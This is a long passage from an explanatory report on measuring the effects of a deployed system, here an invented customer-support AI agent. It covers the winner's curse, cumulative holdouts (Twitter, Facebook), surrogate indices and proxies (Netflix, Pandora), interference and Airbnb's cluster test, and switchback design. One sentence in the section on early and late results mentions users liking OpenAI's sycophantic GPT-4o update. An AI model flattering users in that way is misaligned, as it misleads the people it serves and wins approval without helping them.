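When a team keeps only the improvements that pass a significance test, it tends to overestimate their effects, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the invented company tests 100 small improvements to its agent, each on 10,000 customers per group, and each truly raises the share of solved problems by 0.3 percentage points. An estimate has to reach about 1.3 points to be significant, so an improvement passes only if chance inflates its estimate. About seven will pass, with estimates averaging 1.55 points. If the team ships those seven and adds up their estimates, it will report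 a total gain of about 11 points, while a cumulative holdout would show about two.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) explains that adding people to each experiment reduces the bias, while adding experiments only makes the biased estimate more precise. One solution is to split the people in each experiment, using some to pick the winner and the rest to measure its effect.

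Another is to shrink the estimates. If true effects typically lie within about τ of zero, the corrected estimate is

estimate × τ²/(τ² + s²).

With τ = 0.3 and s = 0.65, the company would multiply 1.55 by 0.18 and get 0.27, close to the truth. But τ has to come from past experiments, and a uniform correction underestimates the rare change that really is excellent. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that shrinks extreme results less, and tests it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. On average, the corrected estimates missed the repeat results by 21% less than the raw estimates did, compared with 12% less for uniform shrinkage. The correction is useful but far from a complete fix, and unlike a cumulative holdout, it does not correct for novelty effects.

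Martini suggests that a team should celebrate if its holdout shows 80% of the summed gains, and suspect its testing process if it shows 20%. These are rules of thumb from someone whose employer sells the tool, but the second would be right about the invented company, which is at about 20%, because its tests are much too small to detect the effects it is looking for.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

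When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed the latest tweets first. It designated another 4%, which had the ranked timeline, as the comparison group. New accounts were randomly assigned in the same way. By 2020 the holdout had nearly two million daily users.

Twitter set up the experiment to judge the quality of its ranking, but a standing holdout can also be used to study questions nobody had in mind at the start. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this one to study whether ranking favoured particular parties. For each party, they measured the proportion of users in each group who saw at least one tweet from its legislators, then divided the ranked group's proportion by the holdout's. An amplification of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means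 ranking doubled it.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party in the study, but in six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. However, the study found no significant link between individual politicians' party and how much ranking increased their reach. Both results can be true, because a party's combined reach grows less if ranking keeps showing its politicians to the same people.

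People with the ranked timeline could switch it off, and Huszár and colleagues correctly kept them in the ranked group. The groups still influenced each other, because held-out users saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. The holdout applied only to the home timeline, so held-out users still got personalised search results and notifications.

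The ranking also kept changing, partly because Twitter used the experiment's results to improve it. The 2020 figures compare people who had been shown rankings from up to four years of successive algorithms with people who had been shown none, so they don't isolate the effect of the 2020 algorithm and can't show the effects of later ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) needed new data, from February 2023, to show that right-leaning accounts still gained more from ranking after Elon Musk bought the company.

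Any operator that updates its AI system during a test has this problem, which Sigerson and colleagues list as unsolved. The invented company is in a fairly good position because many of its customers are new each month. If it records which version of the agent each customer dealt with, it can estimate the effect of June's agent by comparing June's new customers with June's new holdout. A social network can't do this so easily because most of its users already have years of habits.

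### Facebook's group without adverts

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed adverts to a random 0.5% of its users. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, five of whom worked at Meta during the research, used this group to test whether adverts make Facebook less valuable to people. They asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would leave Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum from $5 to $100. Some of those who accepted later got a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then estimated the sum that half of each group, those with adverts and those without, would turn down.

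In the survey, people without adverts valued Facebook at $31.95 and people with them valued it at $31.04, which is not a significant difference. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18, or about 10%. However, people with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues read the survey result as evidence that adverts do little harm to users. The result rules out a large loss, but if adverts also reduced the value of Facebook by 9.4%, the survey could easily have missed it.

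Among people who saw the invitation to the survey, 3.1% of those without adverts completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with adverts, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match Facebook's users as a whole. They also worried that adverts might have driven the most annoyed people off Facebook. Median membership was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days. People with adverts had been members slightly longer, the opposite of what one would expect if adverts drove people away. The difference in valuations was still not statistically significant when the researchers added imaginary users with extreme valuations to even out the groups.

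The holdout compares people who see adverts with people who don't, while advertising to other users still funds Facebook. It cannot show what Facebook would be like if nobody saw adverts, because the company would then have to charge users or spend less on the service.

### The cost of withholding a service

A holdout costs money, because somebody has to maintain the old version, document it and train staff to support it. It may also leave the people in it worse off. If the hypothetical agent raised the share of solved problems by five points, a 5% holdout of 17,300 customers would miss out on about 870 solutions. If the agent lowered the share by one point, the other 329,700 customers would lose about 3,300 solutions. Nobody knows before the test which will happen. Medical researchers justify control groups by the same uncertainty, which is a strong argument for holding people out of a new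 and unproven system.

The argument weakens as evidence accumulates. Once the company is confident that the agent helps, continuing the holdout means withholding that help from some customers. The company can limit the burden on each customer by replacing the held-out customers every few months, but then it can't measure effects that take longer to appear. It should also decide before the test starts what results, good or bad, would end it early.

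Companies routinely experiment on people without their knowledge or consent, and no ethics board reviewed the Facebook advert study. Few people would object to missing some adverts, but Facebook's decision to give some users weaker protection against clickbait is harder to defend, because the company itself considered that version worse. The invented company can avoid the worst of these problems by giving everyone security fixes and safety warnings, and by letting a held-out customer with an urgent problem, such as a leaking gas cooker, use whichever service can answer first. It would still count that customer in the holdout.

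## Judging slow outcomes from fast ones

Operators usually have to decide on a change before a holdout can show its effect on the goal. In its first test, the invented company knows the effect on speed by day 14 but has to wait until day 44 for the effect on solved problems. A company that runs thousands of tests a year won't wait that long for each one, and it can't wait two years if its goal is for customers to still be buying then. It has to predict the slow outcome from faster ones and know roughly how far to trust the prediction.

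### The surrogate index

Medical researchers call a quick measure that stands in for a slow one a surrogate. A cancer trial may record the size of tumours, for example, because survival takes years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measures into a single prediction of the long-run outcome:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X].

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of short-run measures, and X is whatever the operator knew about the person before the experiment, such as age or past purchases. The expression is the average Y among people with those values of S and X.

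The operator first uses records of past customers, whose long-run outcomes it knows, to learn how S and X relate to Y. It then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment and subtracts the holdout's average from the served group's.

Suppose the invented company uses one short-run measure, whether a ticket closed within an hour. In its records from before it used the agent, 82% of problems whose tickets closed within an hour stayed solved, compared with 62% of the rest. The table applies those rates to the first test.

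| Invented figures | Closed within an hour | Of those, stayed solved | Of the rest, stayed solved | All problems that stayed solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 45% | 82% | 62% | 71% |
| Agent, as predicted on day 14 | 80% | 82% | 62% | 78% |
| Agent, as measured on day 44 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 70% |

The index predicts that the agent will raise the share of solved problems by seven points, but it actually lowers it by one. This is a surrogate paradox. Tickets that close quickly are more likely to stay solved, and the agent closes more tickets quickly, yet it leaves fewer problems solved. The staff closed mostly easy tickets within the hour, while the agent also closes hard ones, sometimes with an answer that doesn't work.

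The wrong prediction also looks very precise. With 10,000 customers in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 6.75 to 7.25 points, a fifth as wide as the interval for the goal itself. The interval is narrow because the index is always either 82% or 62%, so it varies much less between customers than the real outcome does. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals don't account for possible bias in the index, and that a precise estimate can badly damage trust if it later proves wrong.

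### What the index assumes

The index requires that there be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no hidden factor distorts the comparisons it relies on. Random assignment ensures this for the comparison between customers with and without the agent, but not for the link between the short-run measures and the long-run outcome, which the company learned from ordinary records. A problem's difficulty affects both how fast its ticket closes and whether the problem stays solved. The company could include difficulty in X only if someone had recorded it.

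In a small example from *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026), a hidden factor doubles the estimated effect. Let T be 1 for customers who get a system and 0 for the rest, and let U be a customer's enthusiasm for the shop, which nobody measures. Visits in the first week are S = T + U, and purchases over the year are Y = S + U. The system's true effect is one extra purchase, entirely through one extra visit. Past customers never had the system, so for them S = U and Y = 2U, and each extra visit goes with two extra purchases. The index is fitted to those customers, so it predicts an effect of two purchases.

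The index also requires full mediation, which means that the system affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures. The invented agent doesn't meet this requirement because it changes the quality of the replies as well as their speed. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks without interesting anybody in the product. An index fitted to data from informative adverts would count those clicks as a sign of future sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error. The invented company could add a measure of whether the customer wrote again within three days.

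Finally, the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes has to hold in the new experiment. If the company's records come from winter, when most tickets are about heaters, its 82% may not apply to air conditioners in July.

An operator can't check these assumptions with the two data sets the method uses, because the past records don't include the new system and the experiment doesn't yet include the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in this setting, so checking them requires at least one experiment that ran long enough to observe the outcome.

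Athey and colleagues carried out such a check on a job-training programme that ran as a randomised experiment in four parts of California, with nine years of results. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and the information about who had received training in the other three places, then tried to predict the missing results. A year and a half of data on employment, earnings and benefits was enough to come close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement. This is encouraging, but it covers one programme, and early employment predicts later employment unusually well. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have passed similar tests.

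Unlike job training, most software changes never end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the ordinary index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stopped when the experiment did. If an update irritates users every day, the index misses the irritation after the experiment ends. The paper's method uses the experiment to estimate how users' behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next under each version, then applies that estimate repeatedly to forecast behaviour up to the date of interest. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with over a million users, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods.

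### How often early and late results agree

An autosurrogate is the short-run version of the long-run outcome, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For the invented company, it would be the share of problems solved and not reopened within seven days. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities broadly agreed that more elaborate indices often do no better than autosurrogates. The specialists also liked that a team can explain why an autosurrogate changed. Autosurrogates work less well for rare events, such as holiday bookings, and for entirely new products.

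Netflix has published the largest test of this approach. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, using the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. A version counted as fit to launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on the 14-day predictions matched those based on the 63-day results in about 95% of cases, and no version judged fit to launch from the predictions was significantly harmful at 63 days.

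The 95% agreement overstates how well the two-week rule works, because most versions weren't worth launching at either date. Of the versions the rule would have launched, 79% also qualified at two months, and it would have launched 65% of all those that qualified. These figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified at two months, so a rule of never launching anything would have matched about 90% of the decisions. Agreement is also higher because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days and comes from the same people.

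Zhang and colleagues still make a good case for short tests at Netflix. A team that finds 65% of the winners needs about 53% more tests to find the same number of winners, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks makes room for up to four times as many tests. This argument works for a company with many small ideas waiting to be tested, but it is much weaker for a single large decision, such as whether the invented company should keep its agent.

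Other companies have found similar agreement about direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 report in which Microsoft could not find any experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Most of the workshop's participants were not very worried about reversals, and thought published work exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. They also acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence. Companies run few long experiments, and tend to run them on their most important changes.

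### Four reversals

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality rules to rank posts for a random group | Impressions (posts shown) up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
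| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | People put more effort into rewording their searches | People came back less often |

In all four cases, the worse product produced more activity at first. Bing's users searched again because their first search had failed, and people click on a clickbait headline whether or not the article is good. It takes people a while to learn that a service wastes their time, and then they use it less. Early activity therefore mostly measures how strongly the product prompts people to act, while later activity depends more on what they got out of it.

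Cunningham and colleagues collected the views of specialists, who often found that lower-quality posts attract more engagement. In 2019, for instance, an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. If that is the usual pattern, many improvements in quality will look like failures in a two-week test. It is just as easy to mistake a decline in quality for a success, as happened when early users liked OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

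An operator can therefore often tell in advance which tests need more time. Besides changes that affect quality, Sigerson and colleagues describe two other kinds of change that need longer tests. Pushing players hard to spend can raise a game's revenue before the players leave. Pricing tests on travel sites can mislead because some people book further ahead than others, so an early result covers only some of the bookings a price will affect.

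If the invented company judges its agent by the number of messages customers send, it should expect a worse agent to score higher, because customers whose problems go unsolved send more messages now and buy less later.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

An early result can have the right sign but be far off in size. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners on its mobile app to nine combinations of audio advert break frequency and length (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The group with the most adverts heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

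By the final month of Pandora's test, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have found about a third of the effect, and Pandora might have concluded that it could safely play many more adverts.

Effects on different outcomes can also take different amounts of time to stabilise within the same company. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users. The effect on whether users returned to listen took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

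Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They applied the usual statistical methods to the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard naturally varying numbers of adverts.

| Method | Effect of one extra advert per hour on listening time | On days with any listening |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
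| Adjusted for age, postcode and past listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertiser demand between cities and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The more sophisticated methods gave worse answers. A likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advert. People who listen all day use up the adverts available to them and then hear fewer, so it looks as if fewer adverts lead to more listening. Following the same listeners over time still overestimated the effect on listening time about threefold. In the non-experimental analyses, more adverts appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase, presumably because people paid to escape the adverts.

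The study shows how hard it is to remove confounding from records of ordinary behaviour, which most surrogate indices use to estimate the link between early and late outcomes. For example, people with a lot of free time will use a service heavily both this week and next year, whatever the company does. None of these methods was a surrogate index, so the study doesn't show how well one would have done.

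### Why past experiments can mislead too

An operator with an archive of long experiments can avoid some of this confounding by checking whether changes that raised early activity also raised later activity, rather than whether people who are active early are also active later. The workshop's participants preferred this approach whenever enough experiments exist.

If each past experiment is plotted as a point, with its measured short-run effect on one axis and its measured long-run effect on the other, a line fitted to the points is misleading because both effects come from the same people. Suppose the invented company runs 50 tests in which both groups get the same agent, so every true effect is zero. In some tests, random assignment happens to give one group more of the easy problems, and that group does better on both day 7 and day 30. The 50 points will therefore slope upwards.

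This is shared sampling error. Across a set of experiments,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors,

where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose the true short-run effects have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2 with the true long-run effects. Each extra point in the short run then goes with 0.2 points in the long run. If the sampling errors in the short-run effects also have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the long-run errors is 0.6, the fitted slope will be (0.2 + 0.6)/(1 + 1) = 0.4, twice the true value.

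Experiment splitting corrects this. The operator randomly divides the people in each experiment into halves A and B, each containing both served and held-out people, and estimates the effects separately in each half. It then calculates

slope = covariance(short-run effect in A, long-run effect in B) / covariance(short-run effect in A, short-run effect in B).

The true effects are the same in both halves, but the sampling error in A is independent of the sampling error in B. On average, both covariances therefore reflect only the true effects, and the slope is 0.2/1 = 0.2. Using the ordinary variance of the short-run effects as the denominator would make the slope too flat, because that variance includes sampling error.

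Splitting can't make up for a small archive of long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that an operator needs at least as many of these experiments as there are measures in its index, and many organisations have too few. Larger experiments also reduce the problem directly.

### Choosing, correcting and blending proxies

Several papers from 2026 offer better ways to choose a proxy or to limit the damage from a poor one. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores a proxy by how closely its effects track the long-run effects, how often the signs agree, and how often the proxy points the wrong way within a particular group of users. In 80 simulated tests built from two public data sets, decisions based on the best proxy agreed with the long-run outcome 98.4% of the time. But the long-run outcome favoured launching in 79 of the 80 tests, so launching every time would have done equally well, and simple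 correlation picked the same proxy. The check on separate groups is more useful. The best proxy pointed the wrong way in 13% of groups in the advertising data and 68% in the video data, although the video data covered only about 7,000 users and some of those reversals may be due to chance.

Netflix judges proxies by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have improved its main long-run metric. The rule with the largest estimated gain used a new proxy. Netflix adopted that proxy and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

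Luck can easily make the results of such comparisons look better than they are. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the online fashion retailer Zalando. When data from the same customers was used both to make a decision and to measure its success, a standard method of choosing proxies appeared to achieve a reward of 0.562. When data from separate customers was used for each, the reward was 0.249.

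Provenzano also found that removing shared sampling error can make it harder to pick the best proxy. Suppose the true effects of proxies A and B have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the goal, and their shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. The measured totals are 2.0 and 1.2, which correctly ranks A first by a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared errors recovers the true values but shrinks the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so the corrected ranking needs about 16 times as many experiments to be equally reliable.

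In simulations based on Zalando's archive, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected method did better because proxies with more shared error also tended to be better proxies. The opposite could be true at a company where clickbait raises clicks and lowers sales. An operator converting a short-run effect into a long-run forecast still has to remove the shared error, since otherwise the forecast will be too large or too small.

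When the operator can observe the goal during the test but only imprecisely, it doesn't have to choose between the goal and the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, bases the decision on a weighted average:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on goal.

The best weight to give the proxy depends on how closely it has followed the goal in past experiments and on how large the new experiment is. In 15 Netflix tests, the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive as the goal, plays. With five million people in each group, the best blend gave clicks a weight of 52%. With 25 million, it gave plays about 90%, because a larger test has less sampling error, which affects plays more than clicks. Chou estimates that the blend would have led to larger gains than either measure alone at every size Netflix uses. Clicks alone would have led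 to larger gains than plays alone even in the largest tests, because plays are still noisy there.

A larger test can be more misleading for an operator that relies on the proxy alone. If a change raises clicks but has no effect on plays, a small test may miss the rise in clicks, while a huge one will almost certainly detect it and lead the operator to launch the change. In Chou's simulations, the rate of such false positives grew with the number of people tested, unless the proxy and the goal were perfectly aligned.

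A different correction is possible when people join a test over several weeks and the outcome is already known for the earliest ones. Prediction-powered inference uses those early customers to measure the index's error:

estimate = measured effect on early customers + λ × (index effect on all customers − index effect on early customers),

where λ is usually between 0 and 1 and is larger when the index predicts well. Suppose the invented company kept adding customers after the first two weeks. On day 44 it knows that the agent's effect on the first group was −1 point, where the index had said +7.0. For all customers so far, the index says +7.2. With λ = 1, the estimate is −1 + (7.2 − 7.0) = −0.8. The index's large error cancels out, and the later customers still contribute some information.

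Chen compared seven methods and recommends this one over the plain surrogate index, which is more precise when its assumptions hold but otherwise unreliable. In data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test for this problem raised a warning in just 11% of trials. But the corrected method requires the early customers to resemble the later ones, and in one set of trials with rare purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

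### When a team starts to chase the proxy

A proxy that worked can stop working because people begin to use it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a participant's example in which activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team that learns this could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the people who responded would differ from those who used to come back unprompted, so it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

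The invented company could go through the same process in a year. Suppose all its past improvements gave customers better answers and raised solved problems by one point for every two points of fast closing. The company adopts fast closing as its proxy, counts each point as half a point of solved problems, and rewards the team accordingly. The team then finds that closing every ticket after the first reply raises fast closing by six points. The proxy predicts a gain of three points in solved problems, but the change lowers them by half a point. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team that tries many ideas and keeps those with the highest scores will eventually find one that raises the score without helping customers.

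Combining several measures makes such tricks harder, since closing tickets early will also make more customers write again. Recent experiments help too, but only if they resemble the change under test. The workshop's participants generally agreed that an index learned from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team that changes ranking, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date.

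For this reason they concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are very valuable for checking an index. A cumulative holdout can serve as one. The choice of experiments also matters, because teams usually stop a test early when the results look terrible. Their archives therefore contain few failures, and an index built only from successes may not detect a harmful change. The invented company could avoid this by choosing at random which of its ordinary tests to extend, and running those to the end whatever the early results, unless customers are at risk.

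## When the people held out are affected too: clusters and switchbacks

A holdout shows what would have happened without the system only if the system doesn't affect the people held out. At a support desk, it usually does. Suppose the invented company's customers waited an average of 20 minutes for a member of staff before it had its agent. If the agent took every ticket first, it would resolve enough of them to cut the wait to 12 minutes. The company tests the agent on half its customers, and the wait falls to about 16 minutes. But the customers the agent passes on to staff join the same queue as the customers in the holdout, so both groups wait 16 minutes. The test shows no difference in waiting time between the groups, although full deployment would cut the wait by eight minutes.

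Statisticians call this interference: one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. The usual checks don't detect it, because the groups are the right size and nobody has moved between them. A larger test would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

Interference can also distort the result for the goal. If staff solve more problems when they are less rushed, the holdout's 71% is higher than it would be at a company without an agent, and the measured effect of −1 point makes the agent look worse than it is.

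### Which way the error goes

An operator deciding whether to deploy a system wants to compare serving everybody with serving nobody. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model that helps to show why an ordinary test measures something else:

outcome = baseline + β × (1 if this unit is served, otherwise 0) + γ × (share of its neighbours served).

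Here β is the direct effect and γ is the indirect effect. A unit's neighbours are the units that share something with it, such as the other customers in a queue. Full deployment changes the average outcome by β + γ. In a customer-level test, both groups have about the same share of served neighbours, so γ cancels out and the test measures only β. For waiting time, β is 0 and γ is −8 minutes.

The test therefore understates the full effect when β and γ have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, it overstates the effect, or gets its direction wrong if γ is larger in magnitude.

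| What the units share | Invented example | A customer-level test tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time that the system frees | The agent shortens the queue for everybody | Understate the benefit |
| Appointments that the system uses up | The agent books the early repair visits and leaves the late ones to the holdout | Overstate the benefit |
| A budget | The agent spends most of the month's goodwill refunds | Overstate the benefit |
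| Social contact | A customer passes the agent's repair tip on to a friend in the holdout | Understate the benefit |
| Files or tools that several agents use | A new version of the agent corrects the repair guide, which the old version also reads | Understate the benefit |

Shared files and tools can hide harm as well. If the new version of the agent put a dangerous error into the repair guide, customers of both versions would get bad advice and the test would show no difference. If it used up the daily quota of a parts-lookup service, the old version would slow down and the new one would look better by comparison. Versions that learn from the same training data can affect each other too.

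### Airbnb's test of its own testing

Airbnb measured the size of this error by running the same price test in two ways at once. For six days in March 2019, it raised guest fees on some listings and lowered them on others, across 2.6 million listings. Holtz and colleagues, some of whom worked for Airbnb, grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, based on which listings people viewed in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomized fees for each listing separately. In the rest, they randomized fees by cluster, so that all listings in a cluster had the same fee change.

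With separate draws, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. With cluster draws, the reduction was 0.277. The gap is about 20% of the first estimate, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 29%. Guests who saw similar flats with different fees probably picked the cheaper ones, so the first estimate included bookings that had only moved from one listing to another. If Airbnb had raised its fees everywhere, these guests would have had no cheaper flat to move to.

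The 20% is a minimum, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that simple marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100%. At Airbnb the estimated error was 29% in places with few searches per available night and 12% in places with many. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction, since a cheap flat can take bookings from its neighbours only if it has nights free.

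It is less likely that hosts were copying one another, because only 21% of them looked at any other listing in their own area in the month before the test.

The cluster draws covered three times as many listings as the separate draws, but the two estimates had almost the same standard error, so the cluster draws gave less precision per listing.

### Choosing a remedy

| Design | What the lottery assigns | Where it works well | Main weakness |
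|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Groups of units that affect one another | Slow effects, and changes that apply to sellers | Fewer units, and some interference between clusters |
| Two-sided randomisation | Buyers and sellers separately | Changes that can apply to one buyer with one seller | Many systems can't work pair by pair |
| Switchback | Periods of time, for a whole market or queue | Fast effects in a single shared pool | The effect of one period can last into the next |

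In two-sided randomisation, the system acts only when the lottery has picked both the buyer and the seller. A delivery app could test free delivery this way, offering it only when a chosen customer orders from a chosen restaurant. Chosen customers would also see restaurants without the offer, and the change in their orders from those restaurants would help show how much business had moved to the restaurants with it. Holtz and colleagues note that this design reduces the bias without losing much precision, but can't test a pricing tool for sellers, because a seller either has the tool or doesn't.

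The invented company could use clusters if it had a separate support desk in each of many countries. With one desk, it could divide its staff between two queues, one for the agent's customers and one for the holdout. But small queues are less efficient than large ones, because staff serving one can sit idle while customers wait in the other. Neither queue would therefore perform as the undivided desk would. Two-sided randomisation doesn't help either, since every pairing of a customer with a member of staff uses the same pool of staff time. The remaining option is a switchback of the whole desk.

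### A two-week switchback

Suppose the company's desk is open day and night. The company divides 14 days into 84 four-hour blocks and randomly picks half of them. In those blocks the agent answers every new ticket first, and in the others all new tickets go straight to staff. Whenever a customer writes, the company logs the current wait for staff. It does this even for customers the agent handles alone, because the agent changes which customers reach staff. It then averages the waits within each block and compares the two sets of 42 block averages.

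If the block averages have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, then

standard error = 4 × √(1/42 + 1/42) ≈ 0.87 minutes,

and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.87, or about 2.4 minutes. Two weeks are plenty for detecting a fall of eight minutes, but the company would usually miss a fall of one.

If the company strictly alternated the two arrangements over six blocks a day, the agent would be on at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. every day, and the company could not separate the agent's effect from that of the time of day. Assigning blocks at random prevents this on average, but pairing each block with the same block a week later works better. A coin toss decides, for example, whether the agent gets Monday noon in the first week or the second, so both sets of blocks contain the same hours and weekdays.

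Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, compared designs on data from a ride-hailing platform and found that this kind of balancing reduced error more than any other choice, including block length.

### Why 20,000 waits count as 84

If 10,000 customers write each week, the company will log 20,000 waits, about 240 in each block. Suppose waits vary around their block's average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Software that treats all 20,000 as independent will report a standard error of 0.15 minutes instead of 0.87. Even if the agent had no effect on the queue, the company would find a statistically significant difference in about 73% of such experiments.

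The error arises because one draw assigned all 240 waits in a block. If two staff call in sick on a Tuesday morning, every customer that morning waits longer, and by chance all those long waits fall on one side of the comparison. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests but has only 20 independent assignments, because the requests are divided into 20 blocks of 1,000.

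A formula from Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, shows how little extra customers help. Pankratev, who works at the delivery company DoorDash, considers several markets, each with its own coin toss in every period. In simplified notation,

variance of the estimate ≈ (4/B) × [σ²ᵢ/n + σ²ₛ × (1/n + 1 + cv²)],

where B is the total number of blocks, n is the average number of observations in each, σ²ᵢ is the variance between individuals within a block, and σ²ₛ is the variance from shocks that hit a whole block. The last term, cv, is the standard deviation of the block sizes divided by their average. As n grows, the individual part shrinks towards zero but the shared part does not.

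In Pankratev's example, shared shocks cause only 20% of the variation, each block has 20 observations on average, and the blocks are very uneven in size. The switchback needs 14 times as much data as an ordinary A/B test to be equally precise, though the ordinary test would estimate the wrong quantity. For the invented company, ten times as many customers would cut the standard error only from 0.87 to 0.86, while four times as many blocks would cut it to 0.44.

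Uneven blocks add to the problem when every observation counts equally, because one very busy block can dominate its side of the comparison. The company avoids this by averaging within each block first. But a quiet night then counts as much as a busy afternoon, even though an average from a handful of customers is unreliable.

An easier way to gain precision is to predict each block's wait in advance, from the calendar and the staff rota, and analyse the differences from the prediction. The prediction must use only information that the agent can't influence. In the simulations reported in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026), adjusting for a good machine-learning prediction halved the standard error, as much as running the experiment four times as long would. In the same simulations, 95% intervals that grouped the errors by market contained the true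 effect only about 82% of the time when there were ten or fewer separate markets.

### Carryover and the length of a block

Carryover is the effect of one period's treatment lasting into the next. When the agent is switched on at noon, for example, the queue still holds the morning's tickets. Suppose the wait takes an hour to fall steadily from 20 minutes to 12, and an hour to rise back after the agent is switched off. The wait averages 16 minutes during each of those hours.

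If a coin toss decides whether each block uses the agent, about half of the blocks follow a block of the other kind. The blocks with the agent will therefore average 12.5 minutes and those without it 19.5, so the company will measure a saving of seven minutes instead of eight. Longer blocks reduce this bias but leave fewer blocks to compare.

| Block length (invented figures) | Blocks in 14 days | Average measured saving | Standard error | Typical total error |
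|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 336 | 4.0 minutes | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| 4 hours | 84 | 7.0 minutes | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 12 hours | 28 | 7.7 minutes | 1.51 | 1.5 |
| 24 hours | 14 | 7.8 minutes | 2.14 | 2.1 |

The total error is √(bias² + standard error²). The table assumes that block averages have a standard deviation of 4 minutes at every block length, which is roughly right if busy spells tend to last for days. One-hour blocks have the largest total error even though their standard error is the smallest.

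The company can remove the bias by discarding the first hour of every block. This loses a quarter of the waits but keeps all 84 blocks. If a busy spell affects all four hours of a block equally, the standard error stays at 0.87. If each hour varies independently, the standard error rises to 1.01 and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.4 minutes to 2.8. Discarding the hour is worthwhile in either case because it removes a bias of one minute. This method would not work with one-hour blocks, because it would discard all the data.

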